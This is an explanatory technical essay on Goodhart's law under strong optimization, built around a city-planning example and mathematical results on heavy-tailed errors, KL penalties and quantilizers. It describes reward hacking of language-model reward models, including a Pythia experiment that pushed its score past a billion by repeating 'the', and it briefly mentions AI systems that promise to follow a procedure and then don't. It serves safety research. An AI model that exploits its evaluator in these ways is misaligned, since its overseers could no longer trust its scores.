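To shrink a score correctly, the city must know the average V of options with that score, which it learns from ordinary drafts. In the traffic example, the fitted line already gives the average V for each plan between 0 and 1, so the city would make no correction and would read a score of 18 as an expected approval of 18.

Demski examines this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian estimates defeat even regressional Goodhart. He asks for calibration, which means that nobody could systematically improve the estimates by raising or lowering them according to their size. If scores above 0.99 turn out to have an average true value of 0.5, a calibrated system learns this and lowers them, and the new top choices score around 0.989. But the system learns this from past overestimates, so calibration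 gives no protection against a kind of extreme option that has rarely or never occurred. In the city's case, the first such option might be the plan the city adopts.

In principle, a Bayesian can handle this too. The city would hold a prior over many possible relationships between U and V, including some that change or break down beyond the tested range, and choose the plan with the highest expected V under that prior.

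The two traffic rules give an idea of how much this demands. Suppose the city gives probability p to the true rule, which turns down, and 1 − p to the one that keeps rising. Ordinary data fit both equally well, so they never change p, and whatever the city believed beforehand decides the outcome. The plan with the highest expected approval is at

x = 5 + 4(1 − p)/p

With p at 0.9, the planner chooses x = 5.4, close to the best plan. With p at 0.5, it chooses 9, where V is 0.9. With p at 0.1, it chooses 41, where V is about −127. V is above zero only if the city's prior probability on the true rule is more than 44 percent. A little doubt about the wrong rule doesn't restrain the planner much, because under that rule every extra unit of strictness looks like a gain.

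Demski gives a more general argument for a similar threshold. If a system maximizes a weighted mixture of possible value functions, he argues, the true one needs a weight above one half for the system to be guaranteed to take it into account. The weights set how the system trades the functions off against each other, so a plan that does well on most of them can be as bad as possible on the true one. For example, a system that gives even odds to wanting paperclips and wanting staples will make only one of them if objects that serve as both are less efficient to make.

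Demski acknowledges that this is a worst case. The candidate functions all got their weight by fitting the same human judgments, so they should agree about a lot. Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the Bayesian approach, replied that the threshold holds only if the true value function is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply whenever a key ingredient is missing, the system has a strong reason to avoid losing that ingredient. The traffic example partly supports both of them. V falls steeply, which is why the planner stops at 41 instead of going on forever, but it stops much too late.

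A more serious difficulty is that the true relationship may not be among the candidates. Demski doubts realizability, the assumption that it is among them, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a system can hold. The *AISC team report* on softer forms of optimization adds that the actions that look best tend to lie away from the regions where designers have data, so a system must rely heavily on prior beliefs about how reliable its proxy is.

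Demski and Garrabrant also argue in *Embedded Agency* that the highest-ranked proposals are the ones that look best to that particular prior. Harms that the prior fails to anticipate don't lower a proposal's ranking, so a strong search will tend to find proposals that cause them. They add that nobody could trust a human's judgment under these conditions either, and conclude that the problem would remain even if a system's judgments about values matched a human's perfectly.

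One commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposed that the system ask its overseers a clarifying question before acting whenever the remaining candidates disagree about a plan, since the answer would be valuable. This works well for the two traffic rules, because one reliable verdict on a plan at x = 10 would decide between them. Demski broadly agreed but thought that asking only postpones the problem. He expected that at some point the remaining candidates will differ in ways that no available question can resolve, and the system will then optimize hard against whatever mixture is left.

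The other option is to select less. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution instead of taking the maximum. If the average overestimate across that distribution is c, the expected overestimate of the pick is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the top fraction. If c is 0.01, this bound is 1 for the top 1 percent but 10,000 for the top millionth, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound depends only on the average size of the errors, so the city wouldn't need to know where they are. But it would have to find a distribution it trusts and estimate c, and it would always be tempted to make f smaller.

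### Objections to the classification

In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic questions whether regressional Goodhart should carry Goodhart's name. The usual formulations, in which a measure stops being a good measure or a regularity collapses under pressure, don't seem to the critic to fit. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure among the tallest players as it was before, though always an imperfect one. The critic accepts that the correlation is weaker within a narrow range of heights but doubts that Garrabrant meant this, and would prefer to keep the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error.

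Regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what Goodhart himself described, because in the normal model the relationship between the estimate and idealized approval survives any amount of selection. Manheim replied to this objection by pointing to a footnote in his paper with Garrabrant, which concedes that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. But a planner that ignores the regressional shortfall will still overvalue the proposals it ranks highest, whether or not anyone calls that Goodhart's law.

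Another objection is that the two effects differ only in degree. Suppose someone judges advisers by how often the advisers agree with them on important questions. Advisers with a similar education will agree more often for reasons unrelated to being right, and an exact copy of the person would agree every time. The first case looks regressional and the second extremal, but it is hard to see a difference in kind between them. In the traffic example, the judge's error also grows smoothly, from 0.02 to 38, and there is no particular x at which noise ends.

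Garrabrant separates extremal from regressional effects because regressional effects can occur alone. Without the circular boundary in his example, the extremal effect disappears, but the top-scored option still falls short of its score. With the boundary, strong optimization becomes counterproductive, which never happens in the plain normal model. He accepts that the two effects can't be completely separated, because regressional effects are present whenever the proxy is imperfect.

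The difference also affects which draft the city should choose, even if the relationship changes gradually. If the effect is purely regressional and the scores are equally noisy, the highest-scored draft is still the best bet. But once higher scores go with lower approval, a lower-scored draft is the better choice.

Extremal Goodhart also overlaps with what machine-learning researchers call distributional shift, where a model is used on data unlike its training data. The commenter who proposed clarifying questions treats the two as essentially the same, but Garrabrant uses "Goodhart" more narrowly, for cases where selecting for a high proxy value leads to the unfamiliar situation. A judge trained in a warm city might score badly in a city with icy roads, but that wouldn't be a Goodhart effect, because optimization didn't cause the change.

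Writers don't always keep to these definitions. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then don't, uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum. That is closer to the extremal type under the 2018 definitions, so readers have to check which mechanism a paper describes.

### A language-model judge outside its training text

For a language-model judge, the ordinary cases are the outcomes people have written about and any examples its developers had people rate. Road-safety plans are ordinary cases. People have argued about speed cameras and crossings for decades, so a model trained on those arguments has a lot of evidence to draw on.

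Now suppose the planner proposes giving every resident a personal AI companion that talks them out of unnecessary car journeys, and predicts that traffic will fall by 60 percent. No city has done this, so nobody has published what people think of it after living with it for ten years. The judge will still return a score. It may draw on text about popular public-health campaigns, which would raise the score, or on text about manipulation and surveillance, which would lower it.

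Such a judge could go wrong in ways that resemble the traffic example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length eventually stops helping. The paper treats failures of this kind as extremal Goodhart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process for learned evaluators in general, in which strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score.

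None of this makes failure certain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that Goodhart's law "is not a theorem about every reward model". A language model may have learned reasons that apply to new cases. People's objections to manipulation are broad, and a judge that has learned them might rightly lower the companion plan's score even though it has never seen a similar plan. A judge that has learned only that friendly, well-organized proposals tend to please people would raise the score.

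Both judges could give nearly the same scores on ordinary drafts, where few plans are manipulative. To find out which judge it has, the city would have to test it on strange plans and compare its scores with verdicts from residents who have had enough time and information to think those plans through. Such verdicts take a lot of work to collect, and the residents would be judging something they have never experienced. Still, the city would probably learn more about how its judge will behave under strong selection from a few hundred verdicts on such plans than from another 10,000 ratings of crossings and speed limits.

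## When does the shape of the error decide whether strong selection helps?

The traffic plans went wrong because the rule connecting U and V changed once the plans became strict enough. Selection can also fail when that rule stays the same. Suppose, as in the normal model, that the judge's error is independent of a proposal's quality. If large errors are common enough, the highest-scored drafts will score well mostly because of error, and a planner that writes more drafts will end up with a worse one.

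Because the error is independent of V, selection can fail to improve on a random draft, but it can't do worse on average. Among drafts with a particular error x, those that clear a cutoff t are the ones with V above t − x, and these are on average at least as good as drafts in general. This holds for every x, so it also holds for all the drafts above the cutoff taken together.

### How much an extra point of quality helps

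Selection works because better drafts are more likely to clear the cutoff. If the cutoff is 5, a draft with a V of 1 needs an error above 4, while a draft with a V of 0 needs an error above 5. The first draft's advantage depends on how quickly the probability of an error above a given size falls as that size increases. This probability, as a function of size, is called the tail of the distribution.

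For the judge with normal errors and a correlation of 0.9, an error above 4 is about 270 million times as likely as an error above 5, and the better draft's advantage grows as the cutoff rises. If the error instead follows an exponential distribution with rate 1/2, it exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), and the better draft is 1.65 times as likely to clear any cutoff. If the error follows a power law, with the probability of an error above x falling like 1/x³, the ratio is 1.95 at a cutoff of 5, 1.17 at 20 and 1.03 at 100, so the better draft has almost no advantage at very high cutoffs.

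A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, as a power law does. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

### One large term or two moderate ones

The same arithmetic determines how an extreme total is likely to arise. Suppose two independent quantities each exceed x with probability 1/x³, and their total is around 20. Both could be at least 10, which has a probability of one in a million, or one could reach 20 by itself, which has a probability of 250 in a million.

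Two independent standard normal quantities can total about 6 if both are near 3, or if one is near 6 and the other near 0. The probability that both exceed 3 is about two in a million, while the probability that either exceeds 6 is about two in a billion. So an extreme normal total usually has two moderately large parts, while an extreme heavy-tailed total usually has one enormous part and one ordinary part.

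*Single big jump principle* (Cook, 2011) explains the general version. When the steps of a process are heavy-tailed, the chance that their sum exceeds a very large x becomes the same as the chance that the largest single step does. This isn't true of light-tailed steps. Rhee (2019) describes the same contrast for whole systems, which fail because everything goes wrong at once when tails are light and because of a few catastrophes when tails are heavy.

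The exact condition is that the distribution is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This means the sum of two independent copies is about twice as likely to exceed a very large x as one copy is. Power laws and lognormal distributions are both subexponential. With n steps the factor is n, because the big jump could happen at any of them. *Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) studies how large x has to be for this approximation to work.

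Suppose the judge's error on a 50-paragraph proposal is the sum of 50 independent heavy-tailed errors, one for each paragraph. Ordinary errors average out, but the chance of a very large total error is still about 50 times the chance of an equally large error in a single paragraph.

The city's score is the sum of two terms, V and X. If X has the heavier tail, an extreme score will nearly always come from an enormous X and an ordinary V.

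### A nearly perfect judge that fails

Suppose V is standard normal and the judge scores 999 of every 1,000 drafts exactly right. It overrates the rest, and a randomly chosen draft is overrated by more than x with probability 0.001/x³ for any x of at least 1. Half of these errors are smaller than 1.26. The correlation between U and V over all drafts is about 0.9985.

| Cutoff on the score | Drafts above it, per million | Share of these that the judge overrated | Average V |
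|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 1% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 7% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 59 | 47% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 97% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 5.6 | over 99.9% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |

The average V peaks at about 3.3, at a cutoff near 3.5, which about one draft in 3,500 clears. Beyond that it falls, and at high cutoffs it is roughly 3 divided by the cutoff. It falls because only about one draft in a billion is good enough to earn a score of 6 on merit, while about five in a million are overestimated by 6 or more.

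A planner that keeps the highest-scored of a million drafts can expect a V of about 0.4 with the judge whose correlation is higher, and 4.4 with the judge whose errors are normal and whose correlation is only 0.9. Choosing between them by correlation would therefore give the worse result.

A test of 10,000 drafts would probably miss the problem, because it has only about an 8 percent chance of including an overestimate of more than 5.

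Heavy-tailed errors can arise from ordinary ones. Mixing normal errors of different typical sizes, as with the familiar and unfamiliar drafts, can produce a power law if the sizes vary widely enough. Student's t-distribution arises this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that algorithms that change their own environment, such as recommender systems, are especially likely to have heavy-tailed errors because feedback loops often produce power laws.

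### Two theorems about cutoffs

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results about what happens as the cutoff t rises without limit. Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average, that X is subexponential, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. More precisely, for some p greater than 1,

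t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0

The average V of the options above the cutoff then returns to the average V of all options. Kwa and colleagues call this loss of the whole benefit of selection "catastrophic Goodhart", though the name doesn't imply a disaster. The city would end up with an ordinary road-safety plan that has a very high score.

The proof sorts the options above the cutoff by their V, using a width h that grows slowly as t rises.

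- Options with V between −h and h need an error between t − h and t + h. A heavy tail is so flat at this distance that every error in the range is about equally easy to exceed, so V is distributed almost exactly as it was before selection.
- Options with V below −h were rare to begin with, and selection makes them slightly rarer.
- Options with V between h and t − h need both terms to be large, which is much less likely than a single big jump.
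- Options with V above t − h would clear the cutoff on merit, but V's tail is so much lighter than X's that almost none exist.

Only the first group matters in the limit, and its average V is the ordinary one.

The extra factor of t is there because an option with a V near t adds about t to the total, so a few such options can raise the average a lot. Suppose V exceeds t with probability 1/t^3.5 and X exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Nearly every option above a high cutoff t will have an ordinary V, but the few exceptions are good enough that the average V still grows roughly as the square root of t. A city that picks one option from this group will usually get an ordinary plan and very occasionally a superb one.

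Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite average and no upper limit, and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0

Normal errors meet this condition, and V can have any kind of tail. The average V of the options above the cutoff then rises without limit.

To see why, compare options with V below any level c, however high, to options with V above c + 1. Options below c need an error above t − c to be selected, while an error above t − c − 1 is enough for options above c + 1. By the condition, errors above t − c become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t − c − 1 as t rises. So the share of the selected group with V below c falls toward zero.

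Kwa and colleagues also simulated best of n, with n from 1 to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and the error a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. With normal error, V rose steadily with n. With lognormal or t-distributed error, V rose and then began to decline at an n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases, and peaked near the end of the range in the sixth. With Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably above zero.

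### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent it

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which developers hope will limit the harm from errors in the scores, can't be relied on to do so if the scores are heavy-tailed. Their Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. However high the target and however small the KL budget, there is another distribution whose average exceeds the target and whose divergence from the original is within the budget.

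The construction moves a small probability onto options with extreme scores. The cost in bits is about

p × log₂(p/q)

where q is the original probability of those options and p is the new one. Suppose scores exceed x with probability 0.001/x³, as they do at the high end for the nearly perfect judge. Only one draft in 10^12 scores above 1,000. If training raises this to one in 100, the average score rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is about 0.32 bits. If training instead puts one draft in 100,000 above a score of a million, the average score rises by the same 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0005 bits. Going further out always makes the same gain cheaper. For a score that follows a normal curve, raising the average by 15 standard deviations takes at least 162 bits.

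In general, the construction puts a probability of c/t on scores above t, which raises the average score by at least about c. If q is the original probability of a score above t, the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) × log₂(1/q) bits. As t increases in a heavy tail, log₂(1/q) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero. In a normal tail, log₂(1/q) grows like t², so the divergence keeps rising.

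Theorem 3 extends this to language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its score, then works out the token-by-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. This works because each token adds to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. The token-by-token divergences between the two models add up to the divergence between the two distributions of texts, so the total is just as small.

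Theorem 2 shows that if V is light-tailed, its average can't rise much when the KL divergence is small, and the possible rise goes to zero as the divergence does. In that case, there are models with enormous scores and almost no KL divergence whose average V is no higher than the original model's. This argument doesn't need V and X to be independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post about the same result, says independence is probably the weakest assumption of the earlier work on cutoffs, and that nothing is guaranteed if V is heavy-tailed.

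The theorems prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. With a fixed penalty weight β on divergence, a model can also reach an enormous score by moving far from the original. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, which could let V rise too.

They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some developers do. In their simplified picture, a system can adjust how good its ordinary outputs are, how often it produces outputs with huge errors, and how huge those errors are. Making the errors larger adds little divergence, so the system makes them very large. Improving ordinary outputs and producing huge errors more often then both use up the remaining divergence. Suppose 1 percent of outputs have an error of 10,000, which adds 100 to the average score. Halving their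 frequency would lower the average by 50 points, while giving up all improvement in ordinary outputs might lower it by only one or two, so the system would give up that improvement.

They also demonstrated the effect in a small experiment. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using a reward model's score as the true value and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The KL target was 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote text made up largely of that word, and the combined score passed a billion. Because they added the heavy tail on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how common such errors are. They also note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

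### When both tails are light

Theorem 6 excludes some light-tailed errors, and this exclusion matters. Suppose V follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, so its average is 1, and the error follows one with rate 1/2, so its average is 2. Both distributions are light-tailed. Among options with a score of u, the density of those with a V of v is proportional to

e^(−v) × e^(−(u − v)/2) = e^(−u/2) × e^(−v/2)

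The score u appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every v. So among options that score u, V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 2, cut off at u. When the score rises from 20 to 40, the average V stays at about 2 and the average error rises from about 18 to about 38.

Selection raises V from 1 to 2 and then stops helping. The condition in Theorem 6 fails because the probability of an error above t + 1 is always about 0.61 times the probability of an error above t, so the ratio never goes to zero.

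Strong selection can still help when errors are exponential. If V has the lower rate, its tail is thicker than X's, and the average V rises almost point for point with the score. If the rates are equal, every split of the score between V and X is equally likely, so the average V is half the score.

This example contradicts Theorem 4 as Kwa and colleagues state it. According to the theorem, under training with a KL penalty and independent error, if V and X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V of the best possible model rises without limit as β goes to zero. That model multiplies each option's probability by 2^(U/β), which equals 2^(V/β) × 2^(X/β), so it reshapes the distributions of V and X separately.

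In the example, as β falls towards about 1.39, the average error grows without limit while the average V rises only to 2. Below that value there is no best model, because moving to even larger errors can always add more to the score than to the divergence penalty. The theorem needs a stricter condition on the error, like the one in Theorem 6, which makes the error's tail fall faster than every exponential.

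### When V has an upper limit

There may be a best possible road-safety plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this case with V spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V averages 0.5 without selection.

If the error is exponential, raising the cutoff increases the average V of the selected drafts until the cutoff reaches 1, and then the average levels off. Above 1, no draft can clear the cutoff on merit alone, and raising it further reduces every draft's chance by the same factor, whatever its V. The correlation between U and V among the selected drafts is then exactly zero. If the correlation across all drafts is 0.9, the cutoff passes 1 when the city keeps fewer than about 14 percent of them, and the average V stays at about 0.86 from then on.

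If the error follows a power law, the average V of the selected drafts rises and then falls back to 0.5 as selection gets stronger. During the fall, selected drafts with higher scores tend to have lower V, because power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. Suppose the error's density falls like 1/x^3.5 and the cutoff is 3. A draft with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 3, and drafts like it that clear the cutoff do so by an average of 2. A draft with a V of 1 needs an error of only 2, and the average margin is 1.3. The worse drafts are less likely to clear the cutoff, but those that do score higher on average.

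El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this, which is to avoid keeping a smaller fraction of options than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

By this rule, a city whose judge has a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49 percent. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule assumes that V is spread evenly over a fixed range and that the error follows a power law. It also treats the variance of V as 1, although the variance of an even spread from 0 to 1 is 1/12. With the correct variance, V peaks when the city keeps roughly the top 10 to 14 percent at a correlation of 0.9, and about the top 4 percent at 0.99.

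The rule can also be far too strict for other distributions. In the normal model there is no limit. For the nearly perfect judge, the rule would stop selection at about the top 5 percent, but V keeps improving until the city keeps only one draft in 3,500.

They also tried lognormal errors. In their numerical results, V rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They couldn't prove this pattern, and they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, V must eventually return to 0.5, because lognormal errors meet the conditions of Theorem 5.

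When V also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether V or the error has the thicker tail. If V's tail is thicker, the correlation between U and V among the top options approaches 1, so hard selection finds options that are truly excellent. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation turns negative and then fades to zero. The decline can start only under very strong selection. In one example, the rule of thumb would have set the limit at selecting about one option in 256, but the harm began at about one in four million.

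### What bounded scores change

Many judges return a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Even a reward model without a fixed scale has a highest possible score, because it accepts texts only up to a certain length and there are finitely many of them. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat errors as effectively heavy-tailed if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

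Suppose the city caps the nearly perfect judge's scores at 3.5, so every draft above that level gets the same score. The planner can only pick at random among the tied drafts, and their average V is about 3.3, however many drafts it writes. If the cap is 6, the average V is about 0.6 once the planner writes enough drafts to reach it. A cap stops selection at a chosen point, but to choose a good point the city would have to know where V peaks, and it can learn little about that from ordinary test drafts.

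Developers can also squash scores with a curve that flattens at the top but preserves the ranking. This helps with a KL penalty, where the size of the scores matters, but makes no difference to best of n, which uses only the ranking. If scores run from 0 to 5 and β is 0.5, training can't raise the odds of any option relative to another by more than a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. A proposal that the original model would write once in 10^30 drafts would still almost never appear.

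It is important to squash each output's score rather than the average score. Kwa and colleagues point out that if developers squash the average and keep the KL penalty, a higher score soon stops justifying more divergence from the original model. The best strategy is then to get a very high average from a few extreme outputs and otherwise stay close to the original model, so V barely improves.

Bounding scores can also hide important differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If developers clip those profits, the system has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Likewise, a judge with capped scores might give the same top score to a plan that saves ten lives and a plan that saves a thousand. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

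A cap on the score makes the error depend on V, even if it didn't before. If the top score is 10 and a plan deserves 12, its score must be at least 2 points too low. The theorems about cutoffs assume that the error is independent of V, so they no longer apply near the top of the scale.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, see mathematical results like these as a reason to expect the worst by default. They argue that the gap between what developers want and what they optimize is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, so under strong optimization V plausibly falls, perhaps without limit. The condition on the error's tail isn't especially narrow, since normal errors and many others meet it, but independence is much harder to satisfy. If the error is independent, V can't fall below its unselected average, so an unlimited fall requires errors that depend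 on V.

The table gives the average V of the selected options as selection on U gets stronger, for errors that are independent of V.

| Tail of V | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Approaches the maximum | Levels off below the maximum | Rises, then returns to the unselected average |
| Normal | Rises without limit | Levels off | Rises, then returns to the unselected average |
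| Exponential | Rises without limit | Levels off if the error's tail is thicker, otherwise rises without limit | Rises, then returns to the unselected average |
| Power law | Rises almost point for point with the score | Rises almost point for point with the score | Returns to the unselected average if the error's tail is thicker by more than a factor of t, otherwise rises without limit |

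## What happens when the error depends on the kind of outcome?

The theorems about tails assume that the judge's error on a proposal is independent of how good the proposal is, which is probably not true of real judges. A judge that has read thousands of arguments about speed cameras will be more accurate about speed cameras than about schemes nobody has tried. If the untried schemes also tend to be worse, the judge's errors will tend to be larger on worse proposals.

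Strong selection with independent errors at worst leaves the city with a draft no better than an ordinary one, but if the errors depend on the kind of outcome, the selected draft can be worse than an ordinary one, even when the errors have light tails.

### Familiar plans and strange ones

Suppose 99 of every 100 drafts are familiar. Their V follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining draft is strange, like the plan to give every resident an AI companion. For strange drafts, V has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 3.

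The judge's errors average zero for both kinds of plan, and within each kind they are normal and independent of V. Over all drafts, the correlation between U and V is about 0.92, and the correlation between V and the error is exactly zero. So if the city used the usual test to check whether its judge tends to overrate bad plans, it would find nothing.

| Cutoff on the score | Drafts needed for one to clear it | Share that are strange | Average V |
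|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 14% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 330 | 34% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 99.7% | −0.3 |
| 10 | 400,000 | over 99.9% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 6 × 10^12 | over 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 2 × 10^24 | over 99.9% | 2.1 |

The average V peaks at a cutoff of about 2.5 and then falls sharply. For cutoffs from just above 4 to about 8, it is lower than the average V of a random draft, which is about −0.01.

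A familiar plan needs a V near 4 to score 4, and such plans are rare. A strange plan can score 4 with an error of 5, which is less than two standard deviations for that kind of plan. A draft that scores 3.9 is equally likely to be familiar or strange, and above that score the probability that it is strange rises quickly. Among strange plans, an extra point of score adds only 0.1 to the expected V, because nearly all of the extra point is error. This is a form of extremal Goodhart.

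A planner that keeps the best of a million drafts will nearly always pick a strange plan with a score of about 11 and a V of about 0.2. Without the strange plans, it would have picked one with a V of about 4.7. If the city shrinks every score by the factor it learned from all its drafts, it will expect the winning plan to have a V of about 9.5.

### When a true theorem misleads

In the mixture, V eventually recovers because the errors on strange plans are normally distributed. Among those plans, V rises without limit as the cutoff rises, as the theorem for light-tailed errors predicts. But V doesn't return to its earlier peak until the cutoff reaches about 30. Only about one draft in 10^25 clears that cutoff, so a planner that writes whole proposals will never reach it.

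A planner that selects paragraph by paragraph might select that hard, but the recovery also depends on the errors following a normal curve out to more than nine standard deviations, which nobody could check. The theorem is true, but it is the wrong guide for a city choosing among thousands or millions of drafts.

The mixture is easier to detect than the rare, enormous errors of the nearly perfect judge. A test of 10,000 drafts would include about 100 strange ones, and the judge would be off by more than 3 points on about 30 of them. Errors that large essentially never occur on familiar plans, so a city that looked at individual errors would notice them. But if only one draft in 100,000 were strange, the same test would probably contain none, while a planner that wrote a billion drafts would still choose a strange one.

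### Unbiased, light-tailed errors

It is not enough for the judge to be unbiased and have light-tailed errors at every level of quality, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, quality V follows a standard normal distribution. When V is between −1 and 1, the judge's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. When V is outside that range, the judge is exactly right.

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, V would rise without limit, by about a fifth of a point for each point of score. In the counterexample, V stops rising because excellent plans no longer get errors that raise their scores, so they need a V of 10 to clear a cutoff of 10. Plans in the noisy band need an error of 9 or more, which is very rare but far more common than a V of 10. Nearly all plans above a high cutoff therefore come from the band.

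The average V then goes to 1, the top of the band, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. A plan with a V of 1 needs a smaller error to reach the cutoff than a plan with a V of 0, and for normal errors this advantage grows as the cutoff rises. At a cutoff of 10, the average V is already about 0.6, compared with 2.1 if the noise were the same everywhere. The example still makes their point, because V stops improving. Oddly, the judge failed because someone made it more accurate on the best plans.

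Moving the noisy band makes the result much worse. Suppose the judge is exactly right except when V is between −3 and −2, where its error has the same standard deviation of 2. Only about 2 percent of drafts fall in this range, so the judge's scores have an overall correlation of 0.96 with V. Selection works very well up to a cutoff of 3, where the drafts that clear it have an average V of 2.9. About one draft in 300,000 scores above 5, and 91 percent of these come from the noisy band, so their average V is about −1.6. As the cutoff rises further, the average approaches −2.

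In this version, the judge scores good and average plans perfectly, and its errors on bad plans have a mean of zero. Strong selection still finds mostly bad plans, because only bad plans can score far above their true value.

### Errors that make V fall without limit

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which V falls without limit as optimization gets stronger. No plan has a V above zero, and the probability of a V below −h is e^(−h), so the average is −1. At every level of V, the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its tail is heavier for worse plans. When V is near 0, the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x⁴. The exponent shrinks toward 3 as V decreases.

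A cutoff high enough to select mostly by error therefore favours the worst plans, because their errors have the slowest-falling tail. Each further increase favours them more, so the average V of the selected plans goes to minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this "infinite Goodhart".

The city could measure the average error and its variance at every level of quality and find no difference between good and bad plans. To see the problem, it would have to compare the largest errors at each level, and a test almost never contains those.

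However, the decline is extremely slow. The lower bound in the proof grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the cutoff. By a rough calculation, the average V reaches about −3.8 when the cutoff is several million times the error's standard deviation, and fewer than one option in 10^23 clears it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a planner wouldn't meet this danger in practice. The mixture of familiar and strange plans does far more damage at ordinary strengths of selection, although V recovers in the limit.

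El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system. At each step the system shows a user a piece of content, represented by a number, and the user says whether they would like a higher or lower one. The user has a fixed underlying preference, but what they want at any moment drifts towards what they have already seen. The measure is calculated as if this drift were much weaker than it is. The simulated versions of the system differ only in how much they change the number after each answer.

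Among 100,000 randomly drawn systems, the measure and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest satisfaction of any system was 56,539, but the system with the highest measured score had a satisfaction of 986. The error comes from a wrong assumption about the user, so it depends entirely on the system's design, with no random noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang see this as a sign that designers can't rule out the risk of Goodhart's law, especially where systems change the people they serve, but not as compelling evidence that the law applies in practice.

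### When U and V are jointly normal

One kind of dependence does no lasting harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let V and the error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b respectively, and covariance c. The covariance is positive if the judge tends to exaggerate differences in quality and negative if it tends to understate them.

For two jointly normal variables, the average of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known one. Since U = V + X, the covariance of V and U is a + c, and the variance of U is a + b + 2c. So

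expected V = U × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The slope has the same sign as a + c because its denominator is a variance, which is positive. The correlation between U and V over all drafts is a + c divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it has that sign too. If this correlation is positive, the average V rises without limit as selection gets stronger, whatever the value of c.

Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for the case where V has a larger variance than the error. That condition is sufficient, because the covariance is at least −√(ab), which is then greater than −a. It isn't necessary, since with a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0, V rises by 0.2 for each point of score, although the overall correlation between V and the score is only 0.45. They also prove that the correlation among the selected options goes to zero for any covariance, as it does with independent normal errors.

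They find that a negative covariance between V and the error increases the average V above a given cutoff. If the judge underrates excellent plans, a score of 4 is stronger evidence of quality than the same score from a judge whose errors are independent of quality. This comparison is slightly misleading, because a score of 4 is harder to reach when the judge underrates excellent plans. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and covariances of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, a plan that scores 4 has an expected V of 3.8, 3.2 and 2.9 respectively. But the best-scored of a million drafts has an expected V of about 4.2, 4.3 and 4.5, so at the same strength of selection, the judge that overrates excellent plans does best.

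A positive correlation doesn't by itself make hard selection safe. The mixture of familiar and strange plans has a correlation of 0.92, and its V still collapses. The guarantee of safety comes from the joint normal distribution, which makes the line through the ordinary cases continue unchanged to every higher score. We can't confirm from the ordinary cases that the line continues this way.

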